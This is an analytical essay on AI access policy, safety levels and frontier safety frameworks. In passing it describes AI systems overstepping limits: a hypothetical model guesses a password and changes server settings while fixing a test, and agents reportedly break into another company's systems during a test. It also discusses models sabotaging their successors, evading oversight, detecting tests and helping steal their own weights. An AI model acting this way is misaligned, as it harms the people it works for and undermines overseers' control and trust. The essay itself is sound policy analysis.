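# Should AI capability thresholds depend on whether a model is safe with care or safe unless used maliciously?

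## The four levels of safety and the line between the middle two

AI companies decide who may use each model they build. Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists which protections a model needs if it has certain abilities. These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, that trigger stronger protections once a model reaches them or the company can no longer show that it hasn't. The protections, called safeguards, reduce the risk without removing the ability. For example, a company can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, or secure the files that hold the model.

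A capability threshold measures how much a model can do, but it doesn't necessarily separate the risk of accidents from the risk of misuse. A technology is *safe with care* if an untrained user who means well could cause serious harm with it, as with an airliner. It is *safe unless malicious* if ordinary use in good faith does no serious harm, as with a kitchen knife. A good-faith user is anyone who intends no harm, whether skilled or careless.

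The difference affects how a company should control access. If a model is dangerous when used carelessly, it makes sense to require training, a licence, or access through a professional. Checking people's motives does little good in that case. If only malicious people can do serious damage with the model, testing competence is a pointless burden, because a competent terrorist will pass. A company that confuses the two risks may deny access to the wrong people.

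### Crawford's scale

The distinction comes from Jason Crawford's short essay *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* (2023), which proposed four levels of safety for any technology. Crawford, who writes about technological progress, thought that people arguing over AI were using different standards without noticing.

| Level | How safe the technology is | Rough rule | Examples | What it would mean for AI |
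|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So dangerous that no one can use it safely | Ban it | The most harmful drugs and chemicals; arguably the worst pathogens and weapons of war | Even a carefully designed system would take over and kill everyone, so development should stop |
| 2 | Safe only if used very carefully | Trained professionals only | Running a power plant, flying a commercial aircraft, prescribing drugs | A few companies control it and offer access through an online service |
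| 3 | Safe unless used recklessly or maliciously | Anyone, perhaps with a basic licence | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs | The biggest risk is a terrorist group or a "mad scientist" |
| 4 | So safe that no one can cause serious harm with it | No special measures | Many household goods; anything a passenger may take on an aeroplane | Hard to build into the technology itself; the whole world's security systems would have to improve |

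The levels resolve a common disagreement about whether AI is safe. If AI is at level 2 or 3, one person can rightly call it safe because trained professionals can avoid the known pitfalls, and another can rightly call it dangerous because a malicious actor could do a great deal of harm with it. Crawford advises drawing a line somewhere on the scale and asking which side of it a technology falls on. For decisions about access, the line between levels 2 and 3 is the one that matters.

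That line is blurrier than the label "safe unless malicious" suggests, because Crawford's third level also excludes reckless use. A drunk driver means no harm, so he is a good-faith user in the sense above, but he still falls outside the conditions under which a car counts as safe. Both middle levels therefore require care, but level 2 requires more of it, because an ordinary lapse by an untrained person can be disastrous. At level 3, a good-faith user would have to ignore risks that any normal user would see. The line between ordinary carelessness and recklessness depends on what a society can expect people to know, which is hardly settled for a technology only a few years old.

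Prescribing a drug is at level 2, but taking the same drug is at level 3, so the levels describe what someone does with a technology at least as much as the technology itself. This matters for AI because both a company's staff and the public use a hosted model. Crawford thought level 2 roughly described companies such as OpenAI, which kept their models on their own servers and gave people access through an online service. Yet in 2023 members of the public were already chatting with those models without training. The trained professionals in that picture are the company's own staff, and the public are more like a plane's passengers.

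### Where AI practice departs from the scale

Used as a guide to access, the scale would allow only professionals to use a technology that is dangerous when handled carelessly, but would let most people use one that is safe unless used maliciously, perhaps with a licence. AI companies, though, restrict access most tightly where they fear malicious use.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided the clearest example in 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the company announced a model called Mythos in April but at first judged models of that class too dangerous to release, because they had become so good at finding security weaknesses in software. Only selected organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public.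 According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it came with safeguards meant to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. At the same time, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* explains that the two are the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for the limited group.

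According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic's stated aim was to spread the model's power widely while keeping its most dangerous capabilities from malicious actors. Although that aim doesn't mention careless amateurs, the resulting arrangement looks like level 2, because trained professionals get the full tool and everyone else gets a version with safeguards. This is an example of vetted access, in which a company gives a more capable or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

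Finding flaws in programs is a dual-use skill, useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, because defenders patch the same flaws that attackers exploit. Companies worry about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Vetting users works only while the company controls access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the company cannot vet the people who use it.

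The practice doesn't flatly contradict the scale. By "safe" Crawford means acceptably safe, which he says depends on the scope and magnitude of the possible harm. A malicious driver can kill dozens of people. Someone who spreads an engineered pathogen might kill vastly more, and a society could reasonably refuse to call a tool that enabled this acceptably safe, however well most people behave with it. Crawford's first level already follows this logic. Armies store nuclear warheads for decades without an accidental detonation, so the most destructive weapons must be unsafe at least partly because of what happens when somebody uses them on purpose.

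But if fear of malice can push a technology up to level 2 or even level 1, its level no longer shows why it is there or which precaution would help. Crawford partly anticipated this. He briefly notes that accidents and deliberate misuse may need different scales, and that the security measures used to keep a technology from criminals and terrorists may not match the level it would get based on accidents alone. He treats weapons as a special case because they are designed to do harm, but notes that knives and arguably guns serve more than one purpose. He also allows that there may be more than four levels, or a continuous spectrum, and that how tightly a society regulates something depends on its value as well as its danger. The caveat about separate scales is the most serious problem for the four-level scheme, and it fits AI companies' practices better than the scheme does.

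Two scales would still miss some harms, because both assume that a person causes the harm, by accident or on purpose. AI models increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a failing test, and the model, finding that it lacks access to a server, guesses the password and changes the settings there. The programmer was neither careless nor malicious, so neither training nor a background check would have prevented this. Here, an "unauthorised model action" means a harmful step that is outside the model's permitted task and that no user requested. The security engineer ekr (2026), in *AI Security Policy*, makes the general point that models can misbehave and cause serious damage even when no adversary is present.

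### Safety outside the model

Crawford also cautions that safety is a property of a technology "as embedded in a social system, including law and culture", not of the technology alone. A car is at level 3 in a country with driving tests, traffic police and seat belts, but may not be in a country without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply a similar idea to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to lure people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A language model can write a very persuasive phishing email, but the text only mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on something. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. To make certain that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including legitimate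 marketing emails.

They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. In each case the request looks innocent because it doesn't reveal the harmful purpose. They therefore argue that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners and blacklists of harmful web addresses.

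If that is right, whether a model is "safe unless malicious" can't depend on the model alone. Malicious users' ability to do serious harm also depends on how good the scanners are, who controls laboratory supplies and how fast companies patch their software. The same model could be at level 3 in a well-defended world but at level 2 in a badly defended one.

The paper acknowledges several limits to its argument, which is mostly about misuse. It suggests that the argument also holds for accidents, though less strongly, which makes sense because careless users often reveal their mistake while malicious ones hide their purpose. If someone asks how to mix two cleaning products that release a toxic gas, for example, the danger is clear from the question, and a model can answer with a warning. The paper also exempts content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children,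 which a model should refuse to produce. Finally, it acknowledges that models kept on a company's own servers have an advantage, because the company can review hundreds of requests from the same account, which makes intent much easier to judge than a single request does.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's title was too sweeping. He argued that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to tell which. That seems correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede it in their own exceptions. The dispute also reflects two professional habits. Engineers who certify cars or medical devices judge a system in its context of use, down to road layout and weather, whereas people who work on frontier AI usually consider what a model could do beyond any particular application.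 *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the engineers' habit "downstream" and the AI field's "upstream". Capability thresholds are upstream tools, but the line between careless and malicious use is largely a downstream matter, since it concerns who is using the system and for what.

Kapoor and Narayanan discuss restricting access in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They write that when a government restricts what companies may release, the burden falls on people who did nothing wrong, and the public may lose a useful tool to keep it from a few bad actors. This is close to the reasoning behind Crawford's third level. They would rather harden schools, hospitals and power grids, but they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They call Project Glasswing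 important but insufficient, because they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Two tests in American drug law

Lawmakers keep the two worries apart when they regulate medicines. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* requires a prescription for a drug that, because of its toxicity, the way patients take it or the precautions it requires, "is not safe for use except under the supervision of a practitioner". A drug's official approval can also impose this limit. The safety test is nearly the same as Crawford's second level, and it does not consider the patient's motives.

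A separate statute, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, sorts drugs into five schedules. For each schedule, the U.S. Code requires findings on a drug's potential for abuse, whether it has an accepted medical use and, for all but Schedule I, the dependence that abuse may cause. A Schedule II drug has a high potential for abuse and an accepted medical use, and its abuse may lead to severe dependence. Potential for abuse decreases from Schedule II to Schedule V.

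The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes the aims of the two statutes as "related to but distinct". The prescription rule is part of a consumer protection law, which protects buyers from unsafe or ineffective products. The schedules exist to stop misuse, and much of the regulation attached to them is meant to prevent diversion, in which legal drugs reach unauthorised users. Companies and doctors who handle scheduled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, keep records and secure their stocks. Most prescriptions don't involve these controls, since the agency once estimated that controlled substances account for only 10 to 11 per cent of prescriptions. A medicine can therefore be too risky to take without a doctor even if nobody seeks it for misuse. Other medicines are both risky and sought for misuse, such as fentanyl,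 which is in Schedule II.

A drug can also be safe for nearly everyone who takes it and still be useful to criminals. Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but it can also be made into methamphetamine. Federal law doesn't require a prescription for it, but the FDA's *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine* describes sales controls unrelated to the patient's health. Shops must keep the packets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook, and the shop must keep their details for at least two years. Each customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, according to the FDA's *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act* (2017).

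The law doesn't separate care from misuse perfectly. "Abuse" in the statute is broader than malice, since people who abuse a drug often harm mainly themselves. Schedule I also requires a finding that the drug lacks accepted safety even under medical supervision, which is a question about care in a law about misuse. Still, officials can find that a drug meets one test but not the other, and they can then require a doctor's judgement if the drug needs care, or identity checks and quantity limits if the concern is misuse.

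Buyers of pseudoephedrine and users of Mythos 5 both face checks because of what someone else might do with the product. Almost anyone with photo ID can buy the cold medicine, while Anthropic at first admitted only a small set of defenders to Mythos 5. This is probably partly because pseudoephedrine is easy to ration by weight. A methamphetamine cook needs a great many packets, so a monthly limit hinders him without affecting someone with a cold. An attacker may need only one working flaw in a widely used program, and a single conversation with the model can provide it.

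## How harm from careless and malicious users adds up

Whether an AI company should vet its users, or would prevent more harm by training them, depends on how many careless and malicious users it has, how often each kind causes harm, and how bad the harm is. A simple formula combines these numbers and adds the harm that AI models do without anyone asking:

Expected yearly harm = (good-faith users × accident rate × harm per accident) + (malicious users × success rate × harm per attack) + (model runs × rate of unauthorised actions × harm per action)

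Here, an accident is serious harm that a good-faith user causes unintentionally. A run is one task that a model carries out.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a million users and one in 100,000 is malicious, which makes ten malicious users. If one in ten of them succeeds each year, there is one successful attack a year, and suppose it does 1,000 units of harm. The other users mean well, but one in 100,000 of them has an accident each year. If each accident does 1 unit of harm, accidents cause about 10 units a year.

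Training that cuts the accident rate tenfold would prevent 9 units of harm, while vetting that removes nine in ten malicious users would prevent 900. Vetting would prevent more because, although good-faith users outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, the average malicious user does ten million times as much harm (100 units a year, compared with 0.00001 for the average good-faith user).

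An accident might also cause 1,000 units of harm, perhaps because a well-meaning student could let a dangerous microbe escape and start the same epidemic as a terrorist. Accidents would then cause 10,000 units of harm a year. Training would prevent 9,000 of those units, and vetting would still prevent 900. The two measures prevent equal harm when an accident causes 100 units.

The first version describes a technology that is safe unless used maliciously, and the second describes one that is at best safe with care. But the second version still has malicious users. Once training has reduced accidents, the remaining ones cause 1,000 units of harm a year, exactly as much as the attacks, so the company would have good reason to vet people as well.

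For the third term, suppose each user starts 100 runs a year and the model takes an unauthorised action in one run in ten million. Across all users, that makes ten such actions a year. If each causes 5 units of harm, the total is 50 units a year.

| Source of harm | Yearly harm with neither measure | With training | With vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents costing 1 unit each | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Accidents costing 1,000 units each | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
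| Attacks costing 1,000 units each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Unauthorised model actions costing 5 units each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither measure noticeably reduces the harm in the last row, because the model oversteps for skilled and honest users too, and removing nine people from a million hardly changes the number of runs. A company can reduce this harm only by changing how the model behaves or limiting what it can access. The harm also grows when people hand more work to the model. If each user started 10,000 runs a year instead of 100, unauthorised actions would cause 5,000 units of harm, five times as much as the attacks, even with the same users.

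### What happens with real estimates

Researchers have done the most work on the second term. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the results across kinds of attack. They also subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI, which lowers the estimated value of vetting. If 2 per cent of the malicious users in the example would have succeeded with other tools, denying nine of them access to the model prevents 720 units of harm rather than 900.

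They also adjust for how a company releases the model. Public access through an online service gets a multiplier of 1, vetted access gets less than 1, and open weights possibly get more than 1, because anyone can strip out the safety training. They acknowledge that these multipliers and most of their other inputs are illustrative guesses. Their misuse calculation does not include accidents.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the attack term into four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts they make, their chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the paper's nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase, though the paper advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. Vetting mainly reduces the number of attackers, so anyone who gets through can still use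 the model to make more attempts, succeed more often and do more damage.

Estimates for biology are even less certain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from attackers who work alone or in very small groups. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an attacker starting an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

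His 90 per cent range for that last figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so the top is about 250 times the bottom. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median of 8,000 deaths and a range at least as wide. In the first version of the invented example, attacks did 100 times as much harm as accidents. With real numbers this uncertain, a company might not be able to choose between measures based on a gap of that size.

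### The few who would destroy at any cost

The case for worrying about a tiny malicious minority comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any given person is very unlikely to want to destroy a city, but in a large enough population somebody will, whether out of ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity.

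Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Asking everyone to be more careful would do "basically nothing" about them.

Reducing their number may not do much either. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the formula above, halving the number of malicious users halves the harm from attacks, because the formula assumes that each attack does separate damage. Bostrom is worried about the devastation of civilisation, and nobody knows whether that would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. He treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if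 the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span six powers of ten, the chance of that is about 5 per cent.

Vetting looks better while a dangerous technique is new and hard to use. Bostrom thinks that if only people in a certain kind of laboratory have the skill and equipment, screening job applicants there could make a real difference for a few years and give people time to develop other defences. An AI company whose model is months ahead of anything the public can download is in roughly the same position. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that such a destructive technology is coming, and his one-in-a-million figure is a guess.

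Bostrom also allows for disasters that nobody intends. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Few people were better qualified to run that test. Training reduces accidents from known hazards, but it can't prepare people for a hazard that their teachers have missed.

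The formula is also weak because it gives every malicious user the same chance of success. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson ask whether biological attacks are more likely to come from a few powerful actors, such as governments, or from many weak ones. In their model, an attacker must succeed at a series of steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to succeed at each one. Weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, but if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably responsible. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

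This happens because the chances of completing each step multiply. In another invented case, a government has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, and 10,000 amateurs each have a 10 per cent chance. With five steps, the government succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and the amateurs together produce 0.1 successes on average. With three steps, the government's chance rises to only 73 per cent, but the amateurs produce ten successes on average.

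An AI model that lets people skip steps could therefore make amateurs the main danger. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers the most. So a model that is very good at only the easy steps may add little risk, and safeguards help most when they keep the hardest step difficult.

Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since criticised AI companies for concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglecting states and organised groups, in a passage that almauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. States call for different precautions from amateurs, since a government can set up a respectable front company to pass an identity check, or try to steal the model.

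### What it costs to keep people out

So far this section has assumed that vetting has no downside, but real checks turn away some people who would have done no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and proposes judging it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches, with each share weighted by how strongly the restriction affects those uses.

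Suppose each good-faith user in the example gains 0.01 units of benefit a year, or about 10,000 units in total. Attacks cause 1,000 units of harm, so the value ratio is 0.1. If vetting stops 90 per cent of malicious users and wrongly refuses 9 per cent of the others, the targetedness ratio is 10. The product is 1, so the restriction prevents 900 units of harm and loses 900 units of benefit. The company would have turned away about 90,000 good-faith users to stop nine malicious ones. If it wrongly refused only 1 per cent, it would lose 100 units of benefit and still prevent 900 units of harm, so debate over vetting should focus mostly on its error rate.

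Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer limiting the harm or punishing the culprit to restricting capabilities, because misuse is easier to tell from legitimate use at those later stages. They think restricting capabilities is warranted when the later measures are insufficient, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that two researchers altered in 2021 to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours, on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Defending a population against new poisons is hard, so Anderljung and Hazell favour giving access to such systems online, with filters and an approval process for researchers who need the dangerous outputs.

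They define misuse as intentional and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetence, so their ratios can help a company decide whether to vet people's motives, but not whether to require training.

Attackers, unlike accidents, also adapt. If half of the nine rejected attackers in the example move to another model that is just as good, vetting prevents 450 units of harm instead of 900. The attacker who gets through is also probably better than average at the attack, since he was able to forge credentials or keep up a cover story. If he has a 50 per cent chance of success, the remaining harm is 500 units, so vetting has halved the harm from attacks rather than cutting it tenfold as calculated with the formula.

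A user can also be both malicious and careless. A criminal who writes a program to damage one company's computers may carelessly let it spread to a thousand others. The formula can count him only as an attacker, even though he harmed everyone but his intended victim through recklessness.

Reducing one source of harm can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people give it) plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that follows instructions more faithfully should take fewer unauthorised actions, but it may also be more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

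### The dispute over accident and misuse

Some researchers would object to sorting harm by intent. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubted that the usual categories help with concrete scenarios. For example, AI might give some people what they want by sacrificing distant or future resources that they don't own or care about, and it is hard to say whether that would be an accident.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) thinks most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, is "structural", as with climate change. He expects companies under competitive pressure to release systems without accounting for the danger to everyone else. He objects to calling the result an accident because that excuses companies that should have known better. He also objects to calling it misuse,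 which suggests a villain, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

In the argument that followed, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if no one in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. He later added that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

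The best reply came two years later in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team that Shah led. The team sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because that determines which precautions work. The four areas are misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend), mistakes (the AI causes harm without realising it) and structural risks. The team says that these areas overlap and don't cover everything. If a misaligned model recruited a criminal to help steal its own files, they would apply the precautions for both misalignment and misuse.

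This seems right about precautions, because a background check won't stop an honest person from making a mistake, whether or not calling it an "accident" excuses anyone. Shah and colleagues also argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole, so a company could accept their judgement and still have many smaller accidents to prevent.

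Krueger's point still applies to the formula's inputs. The formula treats the accident rate, the attackers' success rate and the rate of unauthorised actions as given, but the developer partly sets all three when it decides how long to test a model and how soon to release it. A company that rushes because its rivals are rushing can raise all three rates at once, and neither training nor vetting its users would remove that pressure.

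## What the AI companies' capability thresholds measure

A company's frontier safety framework states which of these harms the company is preparing for. Each capability threshold in it is based on a scenario, such as a terrorist making a weapon with a model's help or a model sabotaging the company that trained it. If the thresholds already distinguished technology that is safe with care from technology that is safe unless used maliciously, the distinction would appear in these scenarios. The relevant details are who or what causes the harm, how skilled they are, and whether a careful, well-meaning user could use the model without causing it.

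Four large developers publish frameworks detailed enough to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 that April. Meta announced the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also in April. OpenAI still applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026.

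All four focus on extreme harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who wrecks a company's database by following a chatbot's bad advice does far less harm than that.

The table gives one reading of each threshold. In the last column, "yes" means a careful good-faith user could use the model without causing the harm in the scenario. "Not necessarily" usually means the model could cause that harm despite the user's care.

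| Threshold | Whose conduct causes the harm | Skill or resources | Would a careful good-faith user be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A malicious person or group | A basic technical background, such as a science degree | Yes |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A malicious team | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist | Yes |
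| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | The model, perhaps misdirected by its developer | At first, mostly AI company staff | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic: automated research | Malicious users or employees, or the model | Anyone up to a team backed by a leading state | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | A malicious novice | A basic relevant technical background | Yes |
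| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | A malicious expert, or whoever connects the model to laboratory equipment | An expert, or little skill if the model does the work | Yes, unless the model acts on its own |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High and Critical | A malicious user or the model | Unspecified; at Critical, the ability to state a goal may be enough | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High and Critical | The developer and the model | OpenAI's own researchers | Not necessarily |
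| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | A malicious actor | Low to medium resources | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | A malicious actor | Unspecified | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | Someone who misuses the model's power to persuade | Unspecified | Not necessarily, as the user may be the victim |
| Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness | The model | None needed | Not necessarily |
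| Google DeepMind: machine learning research | Malicious actors, the developer or the model | Google's researchers, or thieves with enough computing power | Not necessarily |
| Meta: cybersecurity | Mostly malicious users | High or low | Yes |
| Meta: chemical and biological weapons | Malicious groups | Small cells with low or moderate skill, or well-resourced experts | Yes |
| Meta: loss of control | The model and its developer | AI company staff | Not necessarily |

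No threshold in the table depends on an ordinary user's carelessness. The frameworks cover attacks and unauthorised model actions, but largely leave out accidents by users. So the claim that companies implicitly classify models by how much care they require is mostly wrong, though it is partly true when the developer is the one who needs to be careful.

### What the weapons thresholds mean by skill

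Several weapons thresholds mention the user's skill, which makes them look like a test of how much care is needed. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree, or a similar background, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's similar High threshold covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

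But whereas skill reduces the danger on Crawford's scale, as a pilot's training does for an airliner, here it increases the danger, because a terrorist trained in microbiology can do more harm. The companies mention low skill because many more people have a science degree than know how to produce a pathogen, so a model that can help the larger group creates more possible attackers.

Anthropic made this reasoning fairly explicit in May 2025, when it narrowed the list of people its security measures had to stop. It argued that the danger at its lower weapons threshold came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the model therefore added little to the risk.

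The higher thresholds concern fewer and more capable attackers. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the expertise whose scarcity now prevents most groups from developing new chemical or biological weapons. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of the best doctoral programmes. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design, test and spread a new agent without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

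OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology likewise covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The user's training doesn't make either company's scenario safer. A careful virologist with good intentions could safely use a model at either the low or the high threshold.

These thresholds don't explain every restriction on access either. In the most important case of the year, Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find security flaws, although none of the company's four thresholds is specifically about hacking. Anthropic notes that the policy deals with catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns elsewhere.

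### Thresholds for the model and its developer

The remaining thresholds cover models that might act against their developer's wishes and research that might advance too fast for anyone to control. These thresholds come closer to measuring whether a technology is safe with care.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of pursuing goals on their own and hiding what they are doing. Anthropic worries that such models could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, it thinks the threshold applies mainly to models inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

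Anthropic's threshold concerns what the model could do if somebody directed it towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently", so it covers carelessness too. A company could do this inadvertently if its training rewarded the wrong behaviour and nobody noticed. The policy calls for developers to make a strong argument that sabotage won't happen. Their evidence might include code review, internal monitoring, limits on what models can access, and tests of whether the models tend to deceive people.

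Meta goes further in treating the developer's procedures as part of the danger. In its loss-of-control section, the company can no longer evaluate a model before release, or can no longer monitor it in operation. In one scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. This closely resembles the competitive haste that Krueger worried about, and a more careful company could partly avoid it by slowing down.

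Google DeepMind uses a lower tier for its main misalignment threshold. It applies when a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model can reach this threshold without any user doing anything wrong. The company then periodically assesses the model's abilities and tendencies, and covers risky uses by its own staff.

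The thresholds for automated research combine several sources of harm. OpenAI's Critical level covers either a research agent better than any human scientist or a generation of AI progress achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months. Anthropic's threshold is similar. For models that cross it, Anthropic recommends that the developer argue that even users backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends showing that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, won't get significant help, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

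In Crawford's terms, these thresholds put the technology at level 2 for the company that builds it, with the company's staff as the trained professionals. But care may not be enough because, unlike a pilot's plane, a model may be able to recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on sabotage but declines to guarantee that it will, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

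A company can rate the same model differently on the two kinds of danger. When Meta (2026) evaluated Muse Spark 1.1 in July, the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, but its loss-of-control rating was "moderate or lower". Meta released the model after concluding that, with safeguards, the remaining risk in every area was "moderate or lower".

### Astra and the Critical threshold

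OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds concern both malicious users and the model itself, and in 2026 the company had to apply the higher one, Critical, for the first time. A model can reach Critical by finding previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them, without human guidance. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

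On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. After further benchmarks and expert assessments, it decided that Astra met the threshold, and published the decision on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI took weaker action than its framework had called for. In 2025 the company wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Separately, it stopped some training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. By 28 August it had restarted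 a large training run. OpenAI did not mention a new version of the framework in either of its two Astra announcements.

A threshold is more useful when a company decides how it will respond before it has a finished product and rivals to worry about. OpenAI described much stricter controls and delayed parts of the development and release, so one could argue that it specified the necessary safeguards as it went along and the condition for a halt no longer held.

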